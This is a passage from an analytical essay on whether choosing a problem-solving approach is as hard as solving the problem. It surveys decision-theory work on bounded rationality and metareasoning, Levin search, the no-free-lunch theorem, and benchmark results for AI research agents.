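Lipman set out to show that economists can model limited agents without contradicting themselves, and his theorem does that. It is much less useful to the agent. It proves that a complete set of options exists but, as Lipman acknowledges, doesn't provide a way to construct it. Lipman also takes the agent's impressions of the options as given, however mistaken they are. In the domino puzzle, for example, the short proof starts from a question about the colours of the squares. A worker who has never thought of colours may believe that listing placements is the best plan available. In Lipman's model this worker chooses optimally, even though they will still be listing placements when the budget runs out.

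Lipman calls the origin of these impressions an important and difficult problem. He imagines a player with 45,000 strategies, the first of which is worse than the second whatever the opponent does. The player will probably notice this if the two are next to each other in the list, but may well miss it if the second is moved to row 20,000, although the game hasn't changed. The wording and order of a question can likewise affect which approaches a helper notices, and the theorem doesn't show which wording is better.

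The infinite stages matter less for decomposed search than for Lipman's general result. He shows that the numbered stages are enough when each computation has finitely many possible results, no procedure takes more than a fixed number of steps, and no computation uses more than a fixed number of sets of uncertainty. A tree with a fixed budget and answers of limited length roughly meets these conditions. Its workers still need some idea of what each option is worth to pick one.

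### Lin on when to stop

Any decision is made in some way, and choosing that way is a further decision, but in daily life people go up only a few levels before they act. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, the philosopher Hanti Lin (2014) tries to explain what could make it rational to stop there. Roughly, he answers that deliberation has to end after finitely many steps, and that the agent is justified in ending it once more deliberation about how to deliberate is no longer obviously better than taking one of the available acts.

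This requires little of the agent, which is its main attraction. An agent who remembers that large primes are rare can take the gamble without first proving that testing the number would waste time, as long as testing isn't obviously better. Lin mentions a parallel with beliefs. Some philosophers think a chain of justifying beliefs can legitimately go on forever, some that it ends in beliefs that need no support from other beliefs, and some that beliefs support one another as a coherent set. Stopping because there is no obvious reason to continue seems closest to the second view.

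The word "obviously" causes the difficulty. If the agent has to *judge* that more deliberation isn't obviously better, it needs some way to make that judgement, and we have to ask again which way it should use. If the agent only has to lack an obvious reason to continue, careless agents can easily stop deliberating. The worker listing domino placements may never have wondered whether there is another approach, so nothing makes further thought look obviously better, and Lin's condition permits the worker to keep listing. The worker may not deserve blame for this, but the tree's designers still don't get the proof they wanted.

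One could instead require that further deliberation not be worthwhile in fact, whatever the agent thinks. By that standard, the worker's choice was wrong, since a few minutes of thought about colours would have helped a great deal. But a worker who hasn't thought of colours can't use that standard to decide when to stop.

### Thorstad on judging each level separately

Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, sets three conditions for a solution. It should specify exactly which decision problem a limited agent faces, show that the problem usually has a rational answer, and explain how such an agent could plausibly be facing it. He doubts that models like Lipman's meet the last condition. Each higher problem takes more effort to solve and soon brings less benefit, so the limit of an infinite series of them seems remote from anything people do. This objection is fair if the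 model is meant to guide an agent, but Lipman claims only that it describes one.

Thorstad also doesn't think it is enough to say that an agent may stop at some level and do something satisfactory, since one must still show that stopping there is rational. Settling for "good enough" raises further questions, such as how high to set the standard and in what order to look at the options.

Thorstad proposes judging acts and ways of deciding separately. An act is rational if no other act has higher expected utility, and a way of deciding is rational if no other way has higher expected utility once the time and effort of thinking are included. Someone looking for a hotel might take the first room that costs under $150, lies within five miles of a conference, has three stars and offers breakfast. This saves a lot of time and may be the best way to choose. But the person may pass over an excellent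 $100 room six miles away and end up in a mediocre one at $149. Thorstad concludes that booking that room was irrational, even though the way the person chose it was rational.

Many writers on limited rationality would prefer to say that the booking was rational because it came from a rational method. Thorstad objects with a familiar puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Checking every quick inference would take too much time and effort, so a sensible policy for when to check will miss some mistakes. He thinks the policy can be rational even when the unchecked reasoning and the resulting belief are not. If a rational policy always made its results rational, the ten-cent answer would be rational too.

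On this view, the regress does little harm because nobody has to solve all the levels together. A person faces a level only if they have real options there, and Thorstad thinks that on many views this means just the first few. If someone could deliberate at the twelfth level, the rational choice might be to do nothing, because deliberating would take too much time and effort and be too unreliable.

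A serious objection to this comes from a requirement that Mongin's paper calls reflective coherence. A principle should lead to the same conclusion whether people apply it only to their circumstances or also to the way they are applying it. "Maximize expected utility" fails this test in the hotel example. Applied to booking a room, it leads to the room six miles away, but applied to choosing how to book, it leads to a method that misses that room. Thorstad can reply that the two verdicts are about different things, just as a careful driver can have an accident. That reply is reasonable when the aim is to assess what somebody did. But someone looking for a room can't act on the verdict about the room without doing the search that the verdict about method rules out. They can act only on the verdict about method, and they may not know which method has the highest expected utility either.

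Decomposed search also weakens the claim that only a few levels are available. One person soon loses track of thoughts about how to choose a way of choosing, but a worker with helpers can write the question down and send it to somebody else, who can do the same. The limits of one mind therefore no longer explain why the chain should end early. Thorstad's point about resource use still applies, since a twelfth-level question uses budget that could have gone into testing an approach.

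### Which versions of the objection these works answer

Ryle's regress is a termination argument, and we escape it by giving up the demand for planning before every act. Mongin also deals with the termination version. He shows that some chains settle, but that the levels of a firm that optimizes without limit may not. Lipman answers the termination version for the modeller, who can describe the agent completely without an endless series of models. He gives at most a weak answer to the warrant version, because the agent's choice is best only as the agent sees it.

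Lin and Thorstad focus mainly on warrant. Lin says what would justify an agent in stopping, and Thorstad says what would make stopping the correct choice at a given level. Both also accept that the chain can end after a few steps, which addresses the problem of termination for ordinary agents.

None of these arguments answers the difficulty version. Savage and Winter asked what resources thinking uses, and the later writers included those resources in their theories, but they don't estimate them for any particular problem. Mongin's model represents them with a function C₁ that he leaves almost entirely unspecified, and Lipman's treats them as part of how the options look to the agent. A laptop with suitable software can test a 500-digit number for primality in seconds, while somebody with a pencil could not realistically finish, and Lipman's theorem holds for both. A reader could accept all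 of these arguments and still think that finding a good approach takes about as long as solving the problem.

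## Whether choosing an approach is as hard as solving the problem

The difficulty version of the regress objection depends on premise 3, that finding a good approach is about as hard as solving the problem. Computer scientists have studied closely related questions since the 1960s, in work now called metareasoning, which means reasoning about what to think about next and when to stop. Their models usually start with a list of possible computations and the resources each one uses, so the results apply best to a worker who must pick from several candidate questions. These models don't cover how to come up with a promising candidate in the first place, which is an additional problem for someone like the worker stuck on the domino puzzle.

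### What one more piece of thinking is worth

The value of computation is how much one more piece of thinking is expected to improve the final decision, minus the time and other resources it takes. If a question takes two hours to answer and the answer saves five hours of testing on average, asking it has a value of three hours. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1968 that a chess program could control its search this way. Examining another line of play has no value if nothing the program might find there would change its move.

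Valuing computations one at a time isn't always enough, because some are useful only in combination with later ones. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, therefore treat the whole sequence as a single problem, the metalevel decision problem. Its states are the results of the computations so far, and they determine what the reasoner believes. As *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) explains, this differs from an ordinary decision problem, in which the states describe the outside world and the actions are physical. Here the reasoner can either pay c for another computation or stop and take the option that now looks best. If that option has expected utility μ when the reasoner stops, after N computations, then the optimal policy is the one that maximizes the average of

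μ − cN.

### Why an optimal reasoner stops

Suppose the reasoner would get M by stopping at once, and V on average if somebody revealed the true value of every option for free. No amount of computation can yield more than V before costs, so a policy that performs N computations gets at most V − c·E[N], where E[N] is the average of N. An optimal policy must do at least as well as stopping at once, which gives

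E[N] ≤ (V − M) / c.

Because the average is finite, the chance of never stopping is zero. In the example with 32 approaches, perfect advice saves 15.5 hours. If thinking about what to try takes half an hour each time, an optimal worker does it at most 31 times on average.

That limit applies to the average, not to every case. In an example from Hay and colleagues, option A succeeds half of the time, while option B is equally likely to have a success rate of one-third or two-thirds. The reasoner can simulate B before choosing. Suppose a success adds 1 to the reasoner's utility and each simulation subtracts 0.006. The optimal policy is then to keep simulating until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. A pair of simulations cancels out with probability 4/9 (the paper gives 1/3, apparently a slip), so the reasoner runs 3.6 simulations on average, but no fixed number is always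 enough. Hay and colleagues therefore warn in their introduction that an optimal policy could "compute forever", although the probability of this is zero.

The same example shows why looking only one computation ahead is a mistake. After one failed simulation, B looks worse than A, and a success next time would only make them look equal. No single simulation can improve the choice, so a short-sighted reasoner stops. The same thing happens after one successful simulation. This reasoner therefore always runs exactly one simulation and succeeds 52.8% of the time. The optimal policy succeeds 55% of the time and is still slightly better after subtracting the penalty for each simulation (0.528 against 0.522). Hay and colleagues prove that the short-sighted policy can err only by stopping too early, since whenever it would compute, the optimal policy would too. A worker who asks only questions that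 could each change the plan on their own will miss some that are worth asking together.

This theory describes an optimal policy, but the reasoner still has to find one. The term c accounts for each computation but not for the effort of choosing which ones to perform. If that effort is large enough, premise 3 survives.

### The case that choosing is at least as hard

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, argue that accounting for the cost of thinking doesn't make a decision any simpler. Let U(π) be the utility of a plan π and C(π) the cost of evaluating it. A reasoner who ignores the cost of thinking maximizes U(π), and one who takes it into account maximizes

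U′(π) = U(π) − C(π).

But maximizing U′ is a problem of the same form as maximizing U, and evaluating U′ also takes resources, so the same kind of regress arises as for Mongin's firm. Ortega and colleagues add that the higher-level problem is typically harder than the one below it.

They assert this last point without proving it, and it doesn't follow from the problems having the same form. Subtracting a cost can make a problem much easier. Savage's bettor, for example, can simply guess when computing the digit costs more than the prize. Suppose instead that there are a million plans with utilities between 0 and 1, and each evaluation reduces the reasoner's final utility by 0.001. Evaluation can add at most 1 to the utility, so evaluating more than a thousand plans is never worthwhile, however many there are. The reasoner must still decide which plans to evaluate, but if they all look alike,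 any of them will do. Ortega and colleagues conclude only that an agent can't fully account for the cost of its own deliberation. They don't deny that metareasoning can be useful.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) give stronger support for premise 3. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, they prove that three metareasoning problems are NP-hard. Roughly, this means that a method that quickly solved every case of any of these problems could also be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

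Their first problem is to divide time among several tasks. Suppose a newspaper company has delivery trucks in three cities and a few hours of computing time to improve the trucks' routes. With five hours, it saves the most by spending three on the first city and two on the second, but with six hours it should spend all of them on the third. The problem is NP-hard even if the company can predict exactly how much it will save in each city for any amount of computing time.

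In the second problem, the reasoner divides effort among options before picking one. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites, but has time for only some of the possible tests. It should test for silver first, then for gold if it finds silver and for copper if it doesn't. The example illustrates, on a small scale, Harth's point that good questions depend on earlier answers. Choosing the first test is NP-hard in general, even when each option allows at most one test.

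The third problem is the closest to asking subquestions. A robot comes to a gap in the floor that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and has to identify it with a limited number of questions. If it can ask only one, it should ask whether it is inside a building, because no other single answer could identify the gap. If it can ask two, it should start by dropping a small object and listening for it to land. The result can't identify the gap by itself, but the robot can use it to choose the second question. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that choosing such questions is in general PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally believe that this is a higher level of difficulty than NP-hard.

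A further difficulty for helpers in particular is that they can't rate each line of inquiry separately and recommend the highest-rated one. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between three options. The first is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. Finding out the true value of either uncertain option subtracts 0.2 from the payoff. If the third option is worth 0, investigating the first option first is best, yielding 1.05 on average against 1.01 for starting with the second. If the third is worth 1, starting with the second is best, yielding 1.20 against 1.14. So the helper also needs to know what the worker would otherwise do, and decomposed search tends to leave out that sort of context.

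### "At most polynomially harder"

A theorem by Christopher Lin and colleagues (2015) at first seems to favour the other side. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, they study agents whose actions have uncertain results, such as a Mars rover deciding what to do as a sandstorm approaches. At each step, the rover can follow its current plan or pause to improve it, but pausing uses power and lets the storm get closer. Lin and colleagues prove that the time needed to solve this metareasoning problem optimally is at most polynomial in the time the rover's planning program takes to solve the original problem. Metareasoning therefore can't be exponentially harder than planning in this setting.

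Metareasoning can still be much harder than planning. If planning takes a million steps and metareasoning takes the square of that, a computer that performs a million steps a second finishes the planning in one second and the metareasoning in about eleven and a half days. The method used in the proof also requires solving the problem before deciding how long to think about it, because it runs the planning program to the end, records every state along the way, and uses the record to work out when the rover should have paused.

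Christopher Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and call optimal metareasoning utterly impractical. They note that the reasoner would also have to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which starts an infinite regress, and that the theorem assumes the planning program's behaviour is known in advance. Their result rules out a claim much stronger than premise 3, but it doesn't show that choosing is easier than solving.

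Their experiments are better evidence against the premise. They replaced optimal metareasoning with a rough estimate, in which an agent judges the value of another round of planning by how much the last round improved its plan. The agent had to cross a 100-by-100 grid in strong winds. In the simplest of four versions, it did better than agents that planned for a fixed number of rounds or paused at random, even when those agents had the best settings. It did less well in a version where the wind carried it away from the goal while it was planning. In that version, planning for one to three rounds and then moving was close to optimal.

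Christopher Lin and colleagues also tried having their agent look several rounds ahead. In principle this should correct the tendency to stop planning too early, but prediction errors accumulated and the agent performed poorly. They instead had it look only one round ahead and reconsider at every step, so it could go back to planning if it had stopped too soon.

### What the hardness results leave open

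NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as problems grow, so we can't infer from it how long an ordinary case of moderate size takes. Suppose a worker must divide 100 hours among 32 approaches, in whole hours, and knows how much each would achieve with any number of hours. This is Conitzer and Sandholm's first problem. A standard method solves it by adding one approach at a time and recording the best result for every budget from 0 to 100. That takes about 165,000 comparisons, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Conitzer and Sandholm say their first result doesn't rule out such methods. They also point out that the problem becomes easy when every extra hour on a task achieves less than the one before, although many tasks have a setup period in which nothing improves.

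The results also concern finding the best choice, whereas a worker may only need one that is good enough. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (Sung, Shperberg and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot that has several possible plans, such as different routes to a bus that leaves in half an hour, and must decide how long to spend working out the detailed movements for each. Dividing this effort optimally is proved to be NP-hard, but the paper's approximate method performed about as well as an extensive tree search and took negligible computing time. A related problem in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) is also NP-hard, but becomes manageable when the deadlines are known and not too many time steps away.

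More importantly, premise 3 compares the difficulty of choosing with the difficulty of solving, and a hardness result for choosing establishes only the first. In the robot's case, the underlying planning problems are PSPACE-hard. Choosing how to divide the effort can be hard and still take a small fraction of the time that planning takes. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, hardness results show that no method can always choose both optimally and quickly, but they can't show that choosing takes as long as solving.

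They also assume information about the approaches that a worker usually lacks. The calculation with 100 hours was quick because the worker already knew what each approach would achieve. Conitzer and Sandholm likewise give their robot the probability of finding gold and the reliability of its test. A mathematician with 32 possible ways to attack a conjecture has no such estimates, and getting them may be harder than calculating the best allocation from them.

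### Paying for control out of the same budget

AI agents now make hundreds of model calls on a single task, so developers can measure whether deliberating about what to do next helps enough to justify the calls it uses. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a controller assigns tasks to separate workers. In each cycle, the controller reviews the workers' findings, lists possible next steps, judges which is worth the budget it would use, and writes instructions for the workers. The controller's own calls draw on the same budget as the workers' calls. The researchers compared this system with a simpler agent that uses the same workers but chooses each action in a single call, after reading the whole history of the run.

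One test was ProgramBench, which asks an agent to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. Using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and a budget of 400 calls, the elaborate controller scored 56.6% and the simpler agent 62.7%. With 1,200 calls, the elaborate controller led 67.2% to 65.3%. On balance, deliberating about the next step seems to have lowered the score in short runs and raised it in long ones.

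The elaborate controller's lead at 1,200 calls may partly reflect extra work, because it used most of its budget with every model, while the simpler agent with Opus 4.8 stopped after 768 calls on average. But the simpler agent gained only 2.6 points when it roughly doubled its calls between the smallest budget and the largest. Dahal and colleagues also changed several things together, including how much history the controller reads, so the gain needn't come from the deliberation. And since both agents chose their next steps, the experiment compares more deliberation with less. The result still counts against the claim that extra effort spent on choosing never helps, although the point at which that effort becomes worthwhile varies with the length of the task.

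### From 32 approaches to eight

In the example with 32 approaches, testing them in random order takes 16.5 hours on average. Suppose they fall into four groups of eight, each relying on a different technique, and a helper can find out which technique the solution needs. Testing the eight approaches left then takes (1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5 hours on average. The answer saves 12 hours on average, so the question is worth asking if it takes less than 12 hours in total, including the time to write it and read the reply.

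Asking only whether the solution lies in one particular group saves less time. A quarter of the time, the answer is yes, and 4.5 hours of testing remain on average. Otherwise, 24 approaches remain, which take an average of 12.5 hours to test. The overall average is 10.5 hours, so this question breaks even at 6 hours instead of 12.

In this example, a rough answer also gives most of the benefit of a perfect one. Narrowing the list from 32 to 16 saves 8 hours, from 16 to 8 saves another 4, and the remaining halvings save 2 hours, 1 hour and half an hour. A helper who can only narrow the list to eight approaches still saves 12 of the 15.5 hours that a perfect answer would save. The difficulty version is therefore wrong if it assumes that a meta-level question is useful only when somebody answers it completely.

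But suppose nothing observable distinguishes the working approach from the others before a test. Any eight approaches a helper names then have an 8-in-32 chance of including it, the same as eight picked at random. The helper can improve on this only by testing approaches, which takes an hour each. The worker would otherwise spend those hours on the same search, so asking saves nothing and adds the effort of communicating. Ortega and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone looking for the longest straw in a huge, disorderly pile can do little better than pick straws at random until one is long enough. Premise 3 is true in problems like these.

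### Cheap signs of success

Choosing is easier than solving when some sign correlates with success and costs much less to read than a full test. The sign needn't be reliable. Let a helper name a group of eight that contains the working approach with probability q. The worker tests those eight first and the other 24 only if they all fail. This takes 4.5 hours on average if the helper is right and 8 + 12.5 = 20.5 hours if the helper is wrong, so the average saving is

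16.5 − [4.5q + 20.5(1 − q)] = 16(q − ¼) hours.

A helper who is right half the time saves four hours. One who is right a quarter of the time does no better than guessing and saves nothing, and one who is right less often makes the search longer.

Whether research problems offer such signs is an empirical question. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) had experts and language models predict which of two competing ideas from AI papers had performed better in experiments. On 45 pairs from research on language models, a majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance, although each expert spent about nine minutes on a pair. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and which could look up older papers, was right 64.4% of the time. On the full set of 1,585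 pairs it reached 77%, while leading models of the time without this training were close to chance. The descriptions must therefore have contained signs of success that the experts mostly failed to use.

We can estimate what this accuracy would be worth in the example. If a ranking puts the working approach above any given failing one with probability p, then on average 31(1 − p) failing approaches come first, and the search takes

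1 + 31(1 − p) hours.

With p = 0.5 this is 16.5 hours, as before. With p = 0.644 it is about 12 hours, and with p = 0.77 about 8. The time it takes to use the sign also matters. Even a simple knockout among 32 approaches takes 31 comparisons, or more than four and a half hours at nine minutes each. That would be a lot of time to add when a test takes an hour, but trivial when a test takes a month.

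These figures may be optimistic for a new problem. Both ideas in a pair came from the same published paper, so somebody had already thought them worth testing. When Wen and colleagues tried their system on unpublished ideas, it was right 63.6% of the time, well above chance but far below 77%. The 6,000 training pairs also came from experiments that other researchers had already run, and the next researcher can read the signs with little effort only because of that earlier testing.

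A worker also benefits from knowing when a sign is reliable. *SciPredict* (2026) reports that experts correctly predicted the results of only about 20% of experiments in the natural sciences, and that leading AI models predicted between 14% and 26%. But the experts were right about 80% of the time on the questions they considered most predictable, and 5% of the time on those they considered least predictable. The models showed no comparable ability to judge which of their predictions were reliable. An adviser who can admit to having no idea which approach will work saves the worker from following a bad ranking, so the worker can go straight to testing.

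## Stopping with a cheap default

A worker who goes straight to testing is following a default, a rule for what to do next that they don't question. Defaults are the simplest reply to the regress objection because they make meta-level questions optional. A worker can ask "what should I try next?" when a useful answer seems likely, and follow the default otherwise. A helper who is asked can also follow a default, such as naming the first approach that comes to mind. The chain of questions therefore ends as soon as somebody acts without asking. The strength of this reply depends on how many hours the default wastes.

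### Four defaults and what they cost

Testing approaches in random order requires no knowledge of them, and takes 16.5 hours on average in the example with 32 approaches. It works badly if an approach can go on indefinitely without clearly succeeding or failing. Someone trying to prove a lemma by induction may make small advances for weeks, and the rule "pick one at random" has no condition for giving up.

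A time limit solves that problem. The worker spends one hour on each approach in turn, keeps notes, and then repeats the cycle. If the working approach needs t hours, the worker finishes within 32t hours, even if the other 31 approaches never end. But the best limit depends on t, which the worker doesn't know. If t is 10, one-hour turns take 304.5 hours on average and ten-hour turns take 165. If t is 1, one-hour turns take 16.5 hours and ten-hour turns take 156. Short turns also mean repeatedly resuming half-finished work, which Ought's relay players found hard.

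The worker could instead take the first approach that looks good enough, as Simon thought people generally do. Suppose a glance at an approach takes six minutes. The approach that works has an 80% chance of looking promising, and each of the others has a 25% chance. The worker goes through the list in random order, tests an approach at once if it looks promising, and returns to the rest only if all the promising ones fail. The search takes an average of 6.5 hours if the approach that works looks promising and 23.6 hours if it doesn't, or 9.9 hours overall. But if the approach that works is no more likely than the others to look promising, the glances are useless and the average is 19.3 hours.

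Running all the approaches in parallel makes sense when a quick answer matters and helpers are plentiful. But it uses more hours of work, and helpers who start at the same time can't learn from each other's failures.

### Acting when the time runs out

All four rules will sometimes lead to a worse choice than more thought would have produced. Loui (2013), in *Defeasible Decisions*, a paper whose latest references are from 1989, argues that people should simply accept this. He treats each analysis of a decision as an argument that a better-informed analysis can defeat. His example is whether to rent an Alfa Romeo, when there is a 40% chance that his department will pay. He first values the Alfa at

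0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.4,

compared with 2 for an economy car, so he should rent the Alfa. Then he considers how his department chairman would react, which lowers the two values to 8 and −4. The average falls to 0.8, and he should rent the economy car. The second analysis defeats the first because it takes into account everything in the first and something more. A third might defeat the second. When time runs out, he acts on whichever argument is undefeated.

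Loui avoids the regress of deciding when to stop deliberating by "accepting sub-optimality at the highest level". People may still think about whether to continue, and sometimes should, but they don't have to. Likewise, they don't have to work out in advance which considerations are relevant, and Loui admits that many relevant ones won't come up before the deadline.

The deadline has to come from outside the deliberation. Loui remarks that if people needed an argument for acting *now*, they would have to ask whether to look for a counterargument, and the regress would restart. In decomposed search the budget provides the deadline, so his proposal fits well. But the proposal gives no estimate of how bad the final choice might be. For example, if time had run out after the first analysis, he would have rented the Alfa.

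### Running every possible program

Levin search, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973, is an extreme form of default. It applies to problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. The searcher runs every possible program at once and checks whatever each one produces, instead of choosing a method.

The programs don't get equal time. Each is a string of bits, in a code where no complete program is the beginning of another. A program p that is l(p) bits long gets a share of

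2^(−l(p))

of the computing time, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of it. With this kind of code the shares never add up to more than one. If p solves the problem in time t, including the check, it finishes once the whole search has run for

2^(l(p)) × t.

Another program may succeed earlier, but the search never takes longer than this. An ordinary computer can't run all the programs at once, so *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives a version that runs them in turn. It starts with a small time budget, runs every sufficiently short program for its share, and then doubles the budget and begins again. The restarts make the search at most about four times as long.

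The 32 approaches work the same way on a small scale. It takes five bits to name one of 32 approaches, so each gets 1/32 of the time, and a one-hour test finishes within 2⁵ × 1 = 32 hours. The search time grows quickly with program length. If a 20-bit program solves the problem in one second, Levin search may need 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days. If the shortest program that solves it in one second has 40 bits, the length of five characters of ordinary text, the search may need about 35,000 years.

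Theorists nevertheless call Levin search optimal. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* explains that the multiplying factor may be huge but doesn't grow with the size of the problem. Suppose an unknown 40-bit program solves problems of size k in k² steps, and the best program anyone knows takes k³. Levin search is guaranteed to beat the known program, but only once k exceeds 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), Levin writes that this concept of optimality "ignores constant factors completely", and infers that people must have some quite efficient way of guessing built in. *The New AI* describes a later algorithm by Hutter, which spends part of its time looking for proofs that particular programs are correct and fast. This algorithm replaces most of the multiplying factor with a fixed delay, but the delay may also be too long for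 practical use.

Levin search answers the termination version of the regress objection, because it is certain to find a solution if any program can, without anyone asking a meta-level question. If there is no solution, it runs forever, so it still needs a budget. It doesn't answer the difficulty version, because the factor 2^(l(p)) comes from not knowing which program to run. Knowing the 40-bit program in advance would save up to 35,000 years, and Levin search provides no quicker way to find it. It doesn't prove the difficulty version either, since a method with better guesses about which programs to favour might need far less time.

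### Somebody chose the default

An objector can say that a default is an answer to a meta-level question, which the designers settled before the worker arrived. This is true even of Levin search. *The New AI* describes the shares of time as the searcher's initial bias. Those shares depend on the lengths of the programs, which depend on the language they are written in. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to every program, roughly the length of a translator. A theorist can ignore this constant, but in practice ten extra bits multiply the search time by 1,024, which turns 12 days into 34 years.

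The reply is that designers choose a default once for many problems, which spreads the effort of choosing across them, just as caching a strategy does. Loui says that people should tell good strategies from bad ones "off-line", before any particular decision is pressing. The designers also need some way to choose, but they don't have to justify it before they start, so this doesn't restart the regress.

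Stopping with a default does not answer the warrant version of the objection. The designers can show that the default worked well on earlier problems, but that supports using it now only if the new problem resembles them. Even if following the default is rational by Lin's or Thorstad's standards, an overseer has no assurance that it suits the new problem.

### No default is good on every problem

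David Wolpert and William Macready made this objection precise in 1997 with the no-free-lunch theorem. It assumes finitely many candidates and finitely many possible scores. A search method tests candidates one at a time, without repeats, and may use the scores so far to choose the next. If performance depends only on the scores found, then every method has the same average performance after any given number of tests, where the average gives equal weight to every possible assignment of scores to candidates.

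If three candidates can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible assignments of scores. A method that tests two candidates finds a 1 in six of the eight, whichever two it tests and however it uses the first score to pick the second. Weighting the assignments equally makes the scores independent, so the first score gives no information about the other two.

The theorem is a weak objection to defaults in particular, because it covers any method that chooses from past scores, including one that passes those scores to a helper and asks what to test next. On average over all assignments, asking gains nothing either, even ignoring the time it takes. Giving every assignment equal weight is also unrealistic, because most assignments look like random noise, whereas in real problems similar approaches often have similar results.

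A more modest version of the objection is that different defaults suit different realistic problems, and there is good evidence for this. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared six AI research agents, which use a language model to propose, run and revise machine learning experiments. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, but they differed in how they decided what to try next. Each agent ran three times on each of 18 tasks, with 100 experiments per run. The score is the improvement over the starting program, as a fraction of the gap between the worst and best possible results.

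The simplest agent kept a change if it improved the result and undid it otherwise. It averaged 0.192, almost the same as the best agent, an elaborate tree search that scored 0.193. Another tree search scored 0.132. The simple agent did best on tasks where small changes often help, but came sixth where they rarely do. For example, it scored 0.003 on a task about learning from unlabelled images, where the best tree search scored 0.113, but it scored 0.054 on one of the privacy tasks, where that tree search scored zero.

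Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts with the simple rule and switches to exploring several branches if it stops improving. It scored 0.208, a small lead. They designed it after seeing how the others had done on the same 18 tasks, so it needs testing on new ones. But the switching rule is itself a default that takes little computation, because the agent only has to check whether its score has risen recently.

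A worker can also hedge by dividing time equally between two defaults. This takes at most twice as long as the better default would have taken alone, not counting the effort of switching. Dividing time equally among ten takes up to ten times as long as the best one alone. Levin search applies the same idea to all programs, so its guarantee covers many problems but allows so much slowdown that it is of little use on most of them.

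### Search policies in machine learning competitions

Researchers have also tested elaborate selection on MLE-bench, a set of 75 competitions from the website Kaggle to build the most accurate machine learning model. An agent wins a medal if its result would have ranked high enough among the human entries. Some search is clearly better than none here. *AIDE* (2025) describes an agent that searches through a tree of candidate programs. On an easier subset of the competitions, OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 36.4% of attempts with this agent and 7.6% without it. Part of the gain may come from having more tries.

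Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, separated two things that such agents usually combine. The search policy determines which existing program to work on next. The operators are the available ways of changing it, such as fixing a bug, making an improvement or merging two programs. Toledo and colleagues compared three policies. The greedy policy always works on the program with the best score so far. The evolutionary policy keeps a population and favours the higher-scoring members. Monte Carlo tree search picks the branch v with the highest value of

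Q(v) + c √(log N(u) / N(v)),

where Q(v) is the branch's average score, N(v) is how often the search has visited it, N(u) is how often it has visited the parent branch u, and c determines how strongly the search favours neglected branches.

They ran the agents on 22 competitions with the language model DeepSeek R1, using 20 runs of 24 hours for each competition. With AIDE's original operators, the policy made almost no difference. Tree search did about equally well with c at 0, 0.25 and 0.75, and evolution did no better. Better operators raised the greedy agent's medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. Replacing the greedy policy with tree search then raised it to about 47%, a gain small enough to be chance. In runs of up to 90 hours, the two policies did about equally well for the first 50 hours, after which tree search got worse and the greedy agent kept improving for a while.

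This is good evidence that a simple rule for choosing *which program to work on* loses little. It is weaker evidence about choosing *which idea to try*, because the language model makes that choice inside the operators. The improved operators prompted the model for ideas different from those it had already tried, varied how complex those ideas should be, and encouraged reasoning before answering. The model produced about twice as much text as before, so some of the gain from better operators may come from more reasoning about what to try next.

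Several of the same researchers have since qualified the result. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) argue that unreliable scoring confounded the earlier comparison of policies. Their new agent uses eight processors, a newer model and an evolutionary policy. They compared it with a parallel default in which the eight workers start from scratch every time and the system submits the best result. On 30 competitions, the evolutionary agent beat an average of 71.8% of human entries after 24 hours, and the default beat 64.0%. After 72 hours, the figures were 76.0% and 65.2%. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the later gap is more convincing. An evolutionary agent with a single processor had reached 63.5% by then, about the same as the parallel default.

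So it helps to build on earlier results, but the better agent didn't need an elaborate way of choosing which ones to build on. It picks a program at random, favoring better ones. With ten programs, its formula gives the best one a 45% chance of being picked and the second-best 27%. The experiment compares two defaults that both take little computation, and it doesn't include a greedy agent.

Greedy rules do badly in some settings. *ARIADNE* (2026) tested four search strategies on competitive programming problems with equal budgets, and the greedy one did worst, solving 14.55% of the problems in one set. That strategy took the locally best step each time and never went back, whereas the greedy agent on MLE-bench could return to any earlier program that still had the best score.

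### Failing without any sign

A worker can notice when a default produces nothing for hours, and a rule for switching handles that case well. A default that seems to be working is more worrying. Toledo and colleagues found that the score visible to their original greedy agent kept rising over 24 hours, while its true result on hidden test data levelled off and then fell slightly. The agents' medal rates would have been 9 to 13 points higher if they had submitted their best program by true score instead of by visible score, but they had no way to identify that program.

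Hambardzumyan and colleagues trace much of this to how the agents scored themselves. An agent that keeps changing which data it tests on will sometimes get a lucky result and build on it. In some cases a bug in the scoring code produced a perfect score, which no later program could beat. When the researchers scored every program on the same data and hid the answers, the agent kept improving between 24 and 72 hours, while without these changes it stayed at about 56%.

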